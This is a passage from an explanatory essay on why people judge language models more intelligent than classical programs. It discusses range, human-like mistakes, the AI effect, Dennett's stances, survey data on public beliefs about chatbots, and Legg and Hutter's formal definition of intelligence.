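Another way to give a computer range is to fill it with separate programs. Suppose engineers write ten thousand programs, each of which does a different task perfectly. The computer can play chess, plan routes, work out taxes and identify birdsong. It has a far wider range than GPS had, but it seems no more intelligent than a phone with a lot of apps.

A computer with many separate programs can do many things without seeming intelligent. One reason is that its success at chess is no evidence that its tax program works, since different people may have written the two. But this can't be the whole reason. Someone who had tried five hundred of the programs and found no faults would reasonably expect the next one to work too. If a machine seems intelligent because its success at old tasks leads people to expect success at new ones, this computer should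 seem intelligent to that person, but it still wouldn't.

The person would be drawing a conclusion about the engineers, much as someone who owns several good tools from one company expects its next tool to be good. The computer will still fail at the first task the engineers left out. So the explanation needs the stricter condition that people expect the system to succeed at tasks nobody specifically prepared it for. A language model meets this condition whenever a user makes an odd request and expects a sensible reply. The computer with ten thousand programs never does, at least for a user who knows how it works.

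Before companies added language models to them, Siri and Alexa were something like this computer. Engineers had written separate functions for timers, weather, music and so on, and the assistant chose one based on what the user said. People rated Siri and Alexa lower in agency than ChatGPT, which fits the stricter condition, although the two assistants were also worse at conversation.

The comparison becomes less clear when a language model uses tools. A system that calls a chess engine, a route planner and a calculator gets some of its range from separate programs, just as the imaginary computer does. The language model adds the ability to decide which programs to use for a request, in what order, and what to do when the results make no sense. If users find the whole system intelligent but not the collection of programs alone, they are probably responding to this ability rather than to the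 number of tasks.

### Combining skills

Real tasks often need several skills at once, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of skills. A system with 1,000 skills can combine them into 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and more than 166 million groups of three, which is too many for engineers to write a separate program for each.

A user can sometimes combine programs by using one's output as another's input, for example by translating an address and then planning a route to it. But some tasks can't be split into separate steps. Explaining a chess opening to a nervous eight-year-old takes knowledge of both chess and children in every sentence. A chess program followed by a program that rewords text for children wouldn't do it well, because the second program would also need knowledge of chess to select which details it could safely leave out.

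*Skill-Mix* (2023) tests this range. The tester repeatedly picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks a language model to write a text that uses all of them. The number of possible combinations grows roughly as N to the power k, so even with a modest k, the model very probably has to write something quite unlike anything in its training text. This partly addresses Ilić and Gignac's worry about achievement, because a model cannot do well by remembering the answers.

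The number of combinations exaggerates the number of distinct challenges, since some skills go together easily. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) notes that combining two rhetorical skills, or two logical ones, might be easier than combining one of each. The test also covers only writing, and language models do most of the grading, with people checking a sample. A model could do well on it and still be unable to combine skills over a long piece of work, where an early mistake affects what follows.

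### Wide but uneven

By 2026 a single language model can do work that used to take several classical programs, and no classical program has come close to its range. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled the best classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests and plays chess about as well as a strong club player. It can also write software or attempt a mathematical proof.

The main objection is that language models are uneven, so success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course exam but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Newer models are uneven too. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on one kind of planning problem but failed a fifth of the elevator problems, all of which the classical planners solved.

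People's abilities are uneven too. With a correlation of 0.5 between mental tests, a brilliant physicist can still be bad at spelling. But people are used to this unevenness in each other and know roughly what to expect, such as that anyone who can do calculus can also add. Vafa and colleagues imagine a language model that can answer every question about multivariable calculus but none about single-variable calculus. It would have more range than a model that could only do arithmetic, but a user who trusted it with all of mathematics would get more wrong answers.

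A system can therefore have a wide range even though people are bad at predicting what falls within it. The unevenness is stronger evidence of wrong expectations than of a narrow range, and it matters less as models improve. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, giving the AI every problem was a mistake because it solved only 66% of the easy ones, while people solved 78%. If it had solved 90% of both types, giving it every problem would have been the right choice, even if participants still wrongly believed that the problems hard for them were also hard for the AI.

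## Do human-like mistakes make a machine seem more intelligent?

Mistakes can make a machine seem more human, but there is little evidence that they make it seem more intelligent. In studies where people rated a machine's intelligence, mistakes lowered the rating or made no clear difference. The kind of mistake could still help explain why people judge language models and ordinary programs differently, because a wrong answer that makes sense may lower people's opinion of a machine less than a crash does.

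### Turing's wrong sum

When the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he gave some sample questions and answers. In one of them, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing didn't point out the error or say whether a person or a machine gave the answer, but it is what a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds.

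People add five-digit numbers slowly and sometimes make mistakes, so a judge who always got instant, correct answers would probably be talking to a machine. Turing considered the objection that this "deadly accuracy" would unmask the machine, and replied that a machine programmed for the test would make mistakes on purpose. They would have to be mistakes a person might make. No adult would say that two five-digit numbers add up to 12, so that answer would look as suspicious as an instant correct one.

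A judge might take the wrong sum 105621 as a sign of a human partner, but hardly as a sign of intelligence. Anyone who knew they were using a machine would just think it was bad at addition. Turing wrote that a person pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of their poor arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise fail to seem human while doing something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. Researchers therefore need to ask about humanness and intelligence separately, and many have asked only about humanness.

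### Typing errors

In most experiments, typing errors have made chatbots seem less human. In *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, Bührke, Brendel and colleagues had 228 people use a chatbot to book an electric bicycle. One version gave bare instructions, while another introduced itself as Laura, used emoticons and paused as though it were typing. For some participants, the chatbot also made errors such as "Heloo", which the researchers had modelled on those of real typists. The errors lowered Laura's average score for humanness from 6.50 to 5.76. The plain version's score fell from 4.33 to 3.85, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

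Participants blamed the programmers for the errors, and one commented that the chatbot was "not ready for society" until the developer had fixed them. The humanness score also included a question about whether the chatbot seemed competent, so part of the drop may reflect a lower opinion of its abilities.

Westerman, Cross and Lindmark had earlier found much the same with a "chatbot" that was really a researcher answering a set list of questions. Typing errors made it seem less human, and *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) reports that they also made it seem less intelligent. *Beyond Words* (2025) also reports that most studies of chatbots' typing errors found that the errors made the chatbots seem less human.

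Corrected errors are an exception. Bluvstein and colleagues found that they make a chatbot seem more human. In one experiment, 518 people chatted with an agent that made no typing errors, made two and left them uncorrected, or made the same two and corrected them, for example by sending "*help" after "helo". On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated its humanness 3.45 without errors, 3.50 with uncorrected errors and 4.07 with corrected ones. The effect was smaller when people knew they were chatting with a chatbot. In another experiment, a corrected error raised the rating from 2.53 to 3.25 for an agent described as a chatbot, but from 3.14 to 4.97 when its identity was unclear.

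Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes the agent seem to pay attention to what it writes and to care how it comes across. A typo also suggests that the agent is typing with fingers. In the second of these experiments, people expected the agent to be more helpful if it had corrected an error, but the researchers doubt that such harmless errors affected how competent it seemed in general.

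One of the chatbots in these experiments was a classical program that looked for keywords and gave prepared replies, much as ELIZA did. It too seemed more human when it made typing errors and corrected them. So a programmer can produce this effect with a few extra lines of code, and it isn't evidence of how well the program reasons. Language models also seldom misspell words, so typing errors can't explain much about why people find them intelligent.

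### Robots that make mistakes

Robots can make more serious mistakes than a misspelled word. In *To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013), 62 people put away nine kitchen items while a humanoid robot told them where each one belonged. For one group the robot only spoke, and for another it also made matching gestures. For the third, about half of its gestures contradicted its words. For example, it pointed down while saying "put it up there".

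The third group, which saw partly wrong gestures, rated the robot the most human-like, at 2.55 on a five-point scale. The group that saw matching gestures rated it 2.15, and the group that saw none rated it 1.98. Only the difference between 2.55 and 1.98 was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that partly wrong gestures make a robot seem more human-like than no gestures do, but not that they make it seem more human-like than matching gestures do.

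Several people in the third group, who saw the contradictory gestures, told the experimenter that the robot was "cheeky" or "trying to fool" them. They apparently explained its behaviour by crediting it with intentions. That comes closer to attributing agency than a humanness rating does, but it still isn't a judgement about intelligence. Salem and colleagues measured humanness with traits such as curious, jealous and nervous, and did not ask how intelligent the robot was. The third group also failed to put about 11% of the items in the right place, compared with fewer than 3% in the other groups.

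In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) asked people about a robot's intelligence. The 45 participants answered questions from a small humanoid robot and then followed its instructions for building with Lego. For 21 of them, the robot made eight mistakes. It repeated the word "yellow" as though stuck, failed to grip a piece, interrupted, and told people to throw three blocks on the floor.

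| Rating (1 to 5) | Robot with mistakes | Robot without mistakes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 4.30 | 3.93 | Yes |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | No |
| Human-likeness | 1.97 | 2.33 | No |

People liked the robot more when it made mistakes, but they did not find it clearly more human or more intelligent. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect on either. The increase in likability resembles the pratfall effect, in which a blunder makes an impressive person more appealing.

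A study by Ragni and others, which Mirnig and colleagues summarise, is more relevant because the robot's mistakes were in thinking, not in movement or manners. People competed against a robot at a reasoning task and a memory task. They enjoyed themselves more when the robot made errors, but rated it less competent and less intelligent. We would expect this if people judge a machine's intelligence partly by whether its answers are right.

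### Mistakes by language models

People see some of language models' mistakes as human. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), participants rewrote text from language models to make it less human-like. They identified a tendency to err as one human-like feature, and thought mistakes in grammar or fact resembled human error. The study links this to people's expectation that machines make no mistakes. Someone with that expectation could find a wrong answer both human and disappointing.

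People may also react differently to mistakes when a chatbot seems human. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments whose results generally support the idea that minor errors seem more normal when a chatbot seems more human, which makes people less inclined to look for the cause of an error and less likely to react badly to it. If this is right, people may forgive a language model's mistakes because it seems human for other reasons, such as the way it converses. However, a human-like design doesn't always protect a chatbot, since typing errors reduced Laura's perceived humanness at least as much as the plain version's.

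People can also forgive a mistake without being impressed by it. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) considered several kinds of chatbot error, and their comments on invented information were mainly about how far to trust the chatbot and how to use it in future. One participant wouldn't have been angry about a single mistake, but would probably have stopped using the chatbot because it might make another.

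### Which of these mistakes resemble people's?

Language models make some of the same logical errors as people. The argument "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would make cats flowers, since they need water too. People accept the argument about roses more readily than the one about cats because they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, since the argument's subject affects a judgement that should depend only on its form.

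Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models have content effects, as people do. The models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with what is true or believable. A theorem prover such as Wang's has no content effects, because it works with letters and would treat the roses and the cats the same way. In this case the language model is more like a person even though it is less logical than the classical program.

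The models in that study are several generations old, and short arguments like the one about roses are probably too easy to fool the best current models. Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems are a harder and more recent test of whether familiar words help. The best language model lost the smallest share of its solutions when the names were scrambled, so this resemblance to people may be fading as models improve.

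Other mistakes are less like a person's. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models, because they had learned by predicting text, would do better when the right answer was a common sequence of words. They tested this with a simple code that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who knew the code might also sometimes guess a likely word, but could decode both kinds of sentence the same way, by counting letters. An ordinary program of a few lines would decode both without mistakes.

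McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Since o1 is now two years old, its results are a poor guide to how strong this effect is in late-2026 models.

Invented facts are harder to classify as human-like. A language model may supply the title, publisher and page number of a book that doesn't exist. People misremember books too, but someone who has never heard of a book can usually tell that they don't know its page numbers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own uncertainty, and that they can't avoid inventing facts because they must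 always produce an output. The second claim goes too far, because "I don't know" is also an output, and developers can train a model to give it more often.

People may judge a model and a person differently for the same mistake. If a fluent speaker muddles a long sentence, listeners usually blame tiredness or distraction and don't doubt that the speaker knows the grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against ignoring people's slips in this way while expecting near-perfect scores from a model. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias of comparing a machine or animal with an inflated idea of what people can do. This bias would make mistakes count more heavily against language models than they should.

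### Plausible errors and crashes

Ordinary programs often fail in ways that look nothing like a person's mistakes. They stop working, display an error code or reject the input. A missing bracket can prevent a program from running even though any programmer could see where the bracket belonged. A database with no record of a book returns an empty list, which is more useful than an invented title but looks less like an attempt to answer.

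Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error. In an error of functioning, a fault makes the machine behave differently from its design. In an error of conclusion, the machine works as designed but produces a false statement. A failed memory chip causes the first kind, and the wrong sum 105621 could be an example of the second.

One could argue that errors of conclusion make a machine seem intelligent because people can imagine the thinking behind them. The answer 105621 is close to the correct sum, and anyone who has forgotten to carry a 1 can see how someone might reach it. People often explain each other's mistakes this way, so they may assume that the machine also worked on the problem and slipped at one step. An error code gives them no similar thinking to imagine, especially if the same code appears whatever the question was.

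This way of reading mistakes has some justification, because a machine that draws general conclusions from experience should be expected to get some of them wrong, as Turing pointed out. A route planner that uses Dijkstra's method makes no mistakes about the map it receives, but it can't draw conclusions beyond that map. Still, a plausible mistake doesn't prove that a machine can generalize from experience. A programmer could produce Turing's wrong answer with a program that adds the two numbers correctly and then subtracts 100.

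The two kinds of program also differ less clearly in their mistakes than the argument requires. A chess program that looks four moves ahead may take a pawn and lose its queen on the fifth move, which looks like human greed. Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests or make mistakes that few people would. GPT-4o, for example, has tried to move chess pieces it had already lost.

Some evidence suggests that people care whether a mistake makes sense. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, parents were more likely to choose the parenting chatbot after seeing it make understandable mistakes than after seeing it make strange ones. People can also see similar behaviour as a breakdown or as an intentional act, depending on the details. In an experiment by Short and others, which Mirnig and colleagues also describe, a robot cheated at rock–paper–scissors in one of two ways. People thought it was malfunctioning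 when it announced a different gesture from the one it had made, but thought it was cheating deliberately when it changed the gesture itself.

Neither experiment compared a plausible error with a crash, or had participants say which machine was more intelligent. Mirnig and colleagues' robot made both technical errors, such as getting stuck on a word, and social ones, such as interrupting. But the participants who saw mistakes all saw both kinds, and rated the robot only once, at the end.

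A direct test could show five groups of people the same system answering twenty sums. In four groups, the system would fail on the same four sums. The first group would see near misses like 105621, the second absurd answers like 12, the third an error code, and the fourth "I don't know". The fifth group would see twenty correct answers. The researchers would point out the wrong answers, since people might otherwise overlook the near misses, and then ask how intelligent and how human the system seemed.

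If near misses made the system seem more intelligent than an error code did, that would be the first direct support for the argument. The system with no mistakes would probably still be rated most intelligent, in which case human-like mistakes would only reduce how much failure lowers the rating. If "I don't know" made the system seem as intelligent as near misses did, people would appear to value a sensible response to difficulty more than signs of a failed attempt. Classical programs could then seem somewhat more intelligent just by giving better error messages.

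## Does a program seem less intelligent once people know how it works?

Learning how a program works can make it seem less intelligent, especially if people can then predict what it will do. The examples come mainly from simple conversation programs and chess computers. Researchers gave people a short explanation of how language models work, and it did not lower their ratings of the models' mental abilities. But the explanation probably didn't help anyone predict a model's answers.

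### Turing's paper machine

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing argued that whether we find something intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" (quoted in Proudfoot, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*). Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them had worked out its rules.

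Turing described a small experiment to go with this. One man operates a "paper machine" by following written rules for choosing chess moves, using pencil and paper. One of two other men, both poor chess players, sits in a separate room and plays a game without knowing whether his opponent is the other player or the paper machine. Turing thought this player might find it quite hard to tell, and said he had carried out a less tidy version of the experiment himself.

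The operator can work out the machine's moves from the rules, while the player sees only the moves. Turing's argument implies that the player should be more tempted than the operator to think the machine is intelligent. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the player only has to say who is making the moves. Proudfoot takes Turing to mean that observers' responses partly determine whether a machine is intelligent, but the passage can also be read as a claim about psychology alone.

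Turing's condition about a plan explains why nobody thinks the weather is intelligent, even though nobody can predict it in detail a month ahead. Unpredictable behaviour tempts people to imagine intelligence only if it also seems to be aimed at something. If storms kept changing course to avoid new sea walls and came ashore wherever there was a gap, people would start to wonder whether the storms were intelligent.

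Predictable behaviour can also seem intelligent. If a grandmaster's opponent leaves a queen where a knight can safely take it, anyone can predict that the grandmaster will take it. They predict this by asking what a good player would do, so it doesn't lower their opinion of the grandmaster. Turing's claim is more convincing when someone can work out a move from rules without considering whether it is good.

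### Is the AI effect a bias?

Weizenbaum made a similar point when he introduced ELIZA in 1966. He wrote that a program can dazzle even experienced observers, but that once someone explains its workings in plain language, the observer thinks, "I could have written that", and stops regarding it as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his own explanation to have this effect on ELIZA's admirers.

In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people tend to call a system "just computation" once they understand it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the wider pattern, known as the AI effect, in her book *Machines Who Think*. Other fields took over the successful programs, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Reading printed text, for example, was once a central problem in AI and is now an ordinary feature of office scanners.

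Two things could cause the AI effect: a machine can now do the task, and people know how it does it. Both were true of chess programs as soon as they played well, because the people who built them could explain how they worked. Language models can write essays and software, but nobody can explain in detail how they do it. If success alone causes the AI effect, people should already be starting to see language models as less intelligent. If people also have to understand the machine, that could take much longer.

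Critics of the AI effect call it moving the goalposts. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) mentions people who said a computer would be genuinely intelligent if it could beat us at poker, and suggests that "genuine intelligence" just meant whatever computers couldn't do yet. At the time, a poker program had recently lost narrowly to two professionals. Programs have since beaten the best players in the world.

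It's reasonable to change a test of intelligence after a program passes it if the test didn't measure what it was meant to. Good chess is often a sign of wider ability in people, but Deep Blue beat the world champion and could not have played a game of checkers. Chess was therefore a poor test of wider ability in machines.

In the case of chess, the AI effect was partly a correction, because success at chess is weak evidence of wider intelligence in a machine. But people often go further than this justifies and conclude that a chess program has no intelligence even at chess, as Kasparov seemed to when he compared Deep Blue to an alarm clock.

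Denying that a machine is intelligent merely because someone can explain it would be a bias. Suppose neuroscientists worked out exactly how a grandmaster's brain chooses a move. Nobody would conclude that grandmasters had never been intelligent. People would change their minds if the explanation were that the grandmaster received moves through a hidden earpiece, but their reason would be that the moves came from elsewhere, not that they could be explained.

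When people judge a program less intelligent after learning how it works, they may be correcting a mistake or showing a bias. One way to tell is to ask what else the program should be able to do if it were intelligent, and whether it can. Deep Blue's critics could name such abilities that it lacked. Anyone who dismisses a language model's work as "only prediction" needs to do the same for current models. The complaint that they can't plan, for example, was fair in 2024 but out of date a year later.

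### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett first explained the intentional stance with a chess computer. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways in which an opponent might try to predict its next move:

- **The physical stance** uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. An opponent could in principle trace every electrical signal, but the work would be endless. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.
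- **The design stance** assumes that every part works as its designer intended. An opponent who knew the program could follow its instructions step by step. People predict most machines this way, for example when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set.
- **The intentional stance** treats the computer as having information and goals, and asks what the most rational move would be. If the opponent leaves a queen undefended, the computer will probably take it.

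Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. He thought it works when there is reason to assume that something is well designed for its goals and other ways of predicting it are impractical. The weather is also hard to predict, but treating it as intelligent doesn't help because there is no reason to assume it is designed for any goal.

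For Dennett the choice of stance is practical, and the same person can switch between stances. An engineer might use the intentional stance to play against the chess computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it. So people can know how the computer works and still treat it as rational. Treating it as rational doesn't settle whether it really has beliefs, since the predictions are the same whatever people call the information it uses. Dennett also didn't offer the computer as a full model of intelligence, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it can only play chess.

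The chess computers of 1971 were classical programs, so the intentional stance works for ordinary programs as well as language models. It even works for the route planner. A driver couldn't follow its search through millions of junctions, but can often guess the route by asking which way is fastest. So people can find the stance useful without calling a program intelligent.

Predicting a language model requires more assumptions than predicting an ordinary program. To predict a route planner, a person only has to suppose that it knows the roads and "wants" the fastest way. To predict how a language model will reply to someone whose dog has just died, a person has to consider what it knows about dogs and grief, what the user might want, and what would be tactful. This prediction relies much more on the intentional stance, which may be why the stance feels less like a figure of speech when applied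 to a language model.

It's also harder to predict what a language model will do without thinking of it as a person. Nobody wrote its internal procedures, so there are no instructions to follow step by step. People did design its training, and knowing about that training makes some predictions possible. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that GPT-4 would decode a message better when the answer was a likely sentence. But it doesn't help a user predict what the model will suggest for a leaking tap. The easiest way to do that is to ask what a helpful person who knew about plumbing would say. Researchers who study the insides of language models have worked out some of their procedures, but not enough to replace this method.

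However, Dennett warned that intentional predictions go wrong wherever a design has weaknesses. For example, GPT-4o gave good advice about chess tactics but lost track of its pieces, which people could not have predicted from the advice.

If Turing was right, language models should keep seeming intelligent for longer than chess programs did, because even experts can't predict their answers from rules. But this is only a prediction about what people will think, and fully explaining how a language model works wouldn't make it any worse at its work.

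### Who deserves the credit?

Knowing that people wrote a program can also lower opinions of it, because the programmers then get the credit for what it does. Lovelace wrote that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", since it could do only what people knew how to instruct it to do. On this view, a chess program's intelligence belongs to its programmers, just as the ingenuity of a clock belongs to the clockmaker.

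Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that followed from the instructions he gave them. He also expected that people who taught a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, which describes the developers of language models well.

Deep Blue is a difficult case for Lovelace's view. None of the people who built it could play chess as well as Kasparov, so the skill that beat him can't simply have been theirs. They were good at building chess machines, and they deserve credit for Deep Blue's win as a coach deserves credit for a champion's, without having won the match themselves.

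Programmers deserve more credit for some of a program's individual decisions. When a chess program of Shannon's type gives up a bishop to save a rook, it does so because someone had already decided that rooks were worth more.

Credit for what a language model does could go to the engineers who designed its training and the many people who wrote its training text, but none of them wrote the procedures it uses. A model can learn Portuguese even if its engineers don't know any. The writers mostly wrote for human readers and never saw the questions users now ask.

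The authors whose writing a language model learned from deserve more credit for its answer the more closely it follows what they wrote. If the model reproduces a famous poem, the poet deserves the credit. Similarly, a student who recites a proof from a textbook shows the textbook author's ingenuity, but she shows some of her own if she uses the book's methods to solve a new problem. Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems were new, so no author had written out the plans for the models to copy.

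If a new result is enough to earn a program some of the credit, classical programs deserve more than Lovelace allowed, because a route planner also finds routes that nobody had worked out. The remaining difference is that a programmer can identify the rule behind the planner's choice and who wrote it, but nobody can do this for a language model's answer.

### What people think happens inside a chatbot

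Many people have a simple explanation of how language models work, though it's usually wrong. You would expect them not to have one if they found the models intelligent because the mechanism was a mystery to them. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of their data, gives the results.

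| What the chatbot is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

About two-thirds of adults therefore chose a database or a script, both of which a classical program would use. Regular users did no better, as 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database. People knew somewhat more about how AI learns to write. While 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written the rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

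These mistaken beliefs don't seem to stop people from being impressed. Rainie (2025) found in *Close encounters of the AI kind* that 49% of US adults who use language models think the models are smarter than themselves. Only 27% of regular users in the Searchlight poll knew how a chatbot answers. If the users in the two surveys were similar, at least 22% think the model is smarter than themselves but don't know how it answers. Some may only mean that it knows more facts, which they could also say of a database.

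Many people who think a chatbot looks up its answers seem to be impressed by it, even though they presumably assume that an engineer could explain how it works. This counts against the suggestion that drivers don't find their route planner intelligent because they assume an engineer could explain it.

People may hold these beliefs less firmly than the poll suggests. The shares for its four answers add up to 100%, so people who had no idea apparently had to guess, and a database is a reasonable guess. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do, so they used words such as "thinking" and "reading". Someone might choose "database" in a poll and still talk about the chatbot as though it thinks.

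### What changes when people know more

The best direct evidence comes from the short-video experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video.

The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. In "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", for example, clues such as "summer" make "beach" or "mountains" likely. The tool video gave examples of how to use the models and offered tips for asking questions, while the companion video described the models as "social and intelligent beings".

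Chen and colleagues found that the machine video did not lower people's ratings of language models' mental capacities, although it should have if learning about the mechanism makes the models seem less intelligent. The companion group's average rating across the forty capacities was 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups together and 2.44 for people who saw no video. (The averages quoted earlier, from a previous version of the study, were higher but showed the same pattern.) The machine video even made people feel more positive about language models, averaging 4.98 out of 7 compared with 4.48 for no video.

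The researchers repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people and ten of the capacities, including "having intelligence", and again only the companion video raised the ratings. Participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that sometimes contradicted itself. When it did, people who had seen the machine video gave the same answer as the chatbot 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. The explanation seems to have made them more alert to faulty answers without changing their view of what language models can do in general.

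This only partly tests Turing's claim, because the videos explained language models without making them predictable. Someone who has learned ELIZA's rules can predict its next reply, but nobody can do this for ChatGPT after a five-minute video, or even after years of research. The videos also mentioned that a person would need thousands of years to read as much text as a model learns from, which could have made the models seem more impressive.

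One result does look like the AI effect. Five of the ten capacities were cognitive, such as reasoning, remembering and having intelligence, and their average rating fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, even though language models had improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. If so, familiarity can lower people's opinion of a machine even when they don't understand it. But the researchers screened participants by knowledge of AI the first time and by use of language models the second time, so the fall may only reflect a difference in who took part.

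*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared people who already knew different amounts about AI. In one study, 1,000 people took a 17-question test about AI. They also rated their agreement with statements such as that AI "seems like wizardry", and how capable AI was of seven tasks, including writing a news article and driving a car. People who knew less about AI found it more magical, felt more awe and were more eager to use it, but thought it was less capable. On average, people who answered five more questions correctly rated AI about 0.65 points lower for magic and about 0.35 points higher for capability, on seven-point scales.

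Weizenbaum may therefore have been right that explaining a program destroys its magic, but people can stop finding a program magical and still think highly of what it can do. Judgements of intelligence could depend on either the sense of magic or the opinion of the program's abilities, and Tully and colleagues did not ask about intelligence. They also did not teach anyone about AI, so the people who knew more about it may have differed from the others in other ways.

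A survey by Højer and colleagues gives some support to the idea that knowing how a program works makes people more sceptical of its intelligence. Computational linguists were much less likely than cognitive scientists to call language models intelligent. They probably know more about how the models work, but their professional views about what it takes to understand language could also explain the difference.

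Tully and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the task. They asked another 1,006 people whether they would prefer a person or AI to do various tasks. When a task seemed to need something distinctly human, such as a sense of humour, people who knew less about AI were more willing to leave it to AI than people who knew more. They were less willing when the task needed only abilities that people readily credit to machines, such as logic or calculation. The researchers argue that AI seems magical when people can't see how it does something they thought only a person could do. This would explain why a driver who knows nothing about Dijkstra's method can still be unimpressed by a route planner, since finding the fastest road never seemed to need a human quality.

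## Do formal definitions of intelligence separate the two kinds of program?

Formal definitions of intelligence mostly rank language models above chess engines, but they don't separate language models from classical programs in general. Under the four definitions discussed here, a system ranks higher if it handles many kinds of task or unfamiliar ones, and a chess engine does neither. But a very simple learning program can outrank a chess engine, even though a person wrote every step of both. The definitions also differ in how much credit they give a language model for skills it learned from a vast amount of text.

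### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that intelligence, in its most general form, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula.

The formula treats every task as a game in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the goal, so it has to learn it from the rewards,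 as a laboratory animal does.

An agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ means that the formula adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment pays more than 1 in total, so V is between 0 and 1.
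- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

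There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. The weights are meant to reward agents that favor simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

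Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward at 2 bits | Reward at 5 bits | Reward at 10 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.169 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A chess engine, like the specialist in the most complex environment, does one complicated thing perfectly and scores almost nothing for it. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue's universal intelligence as "very low". They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

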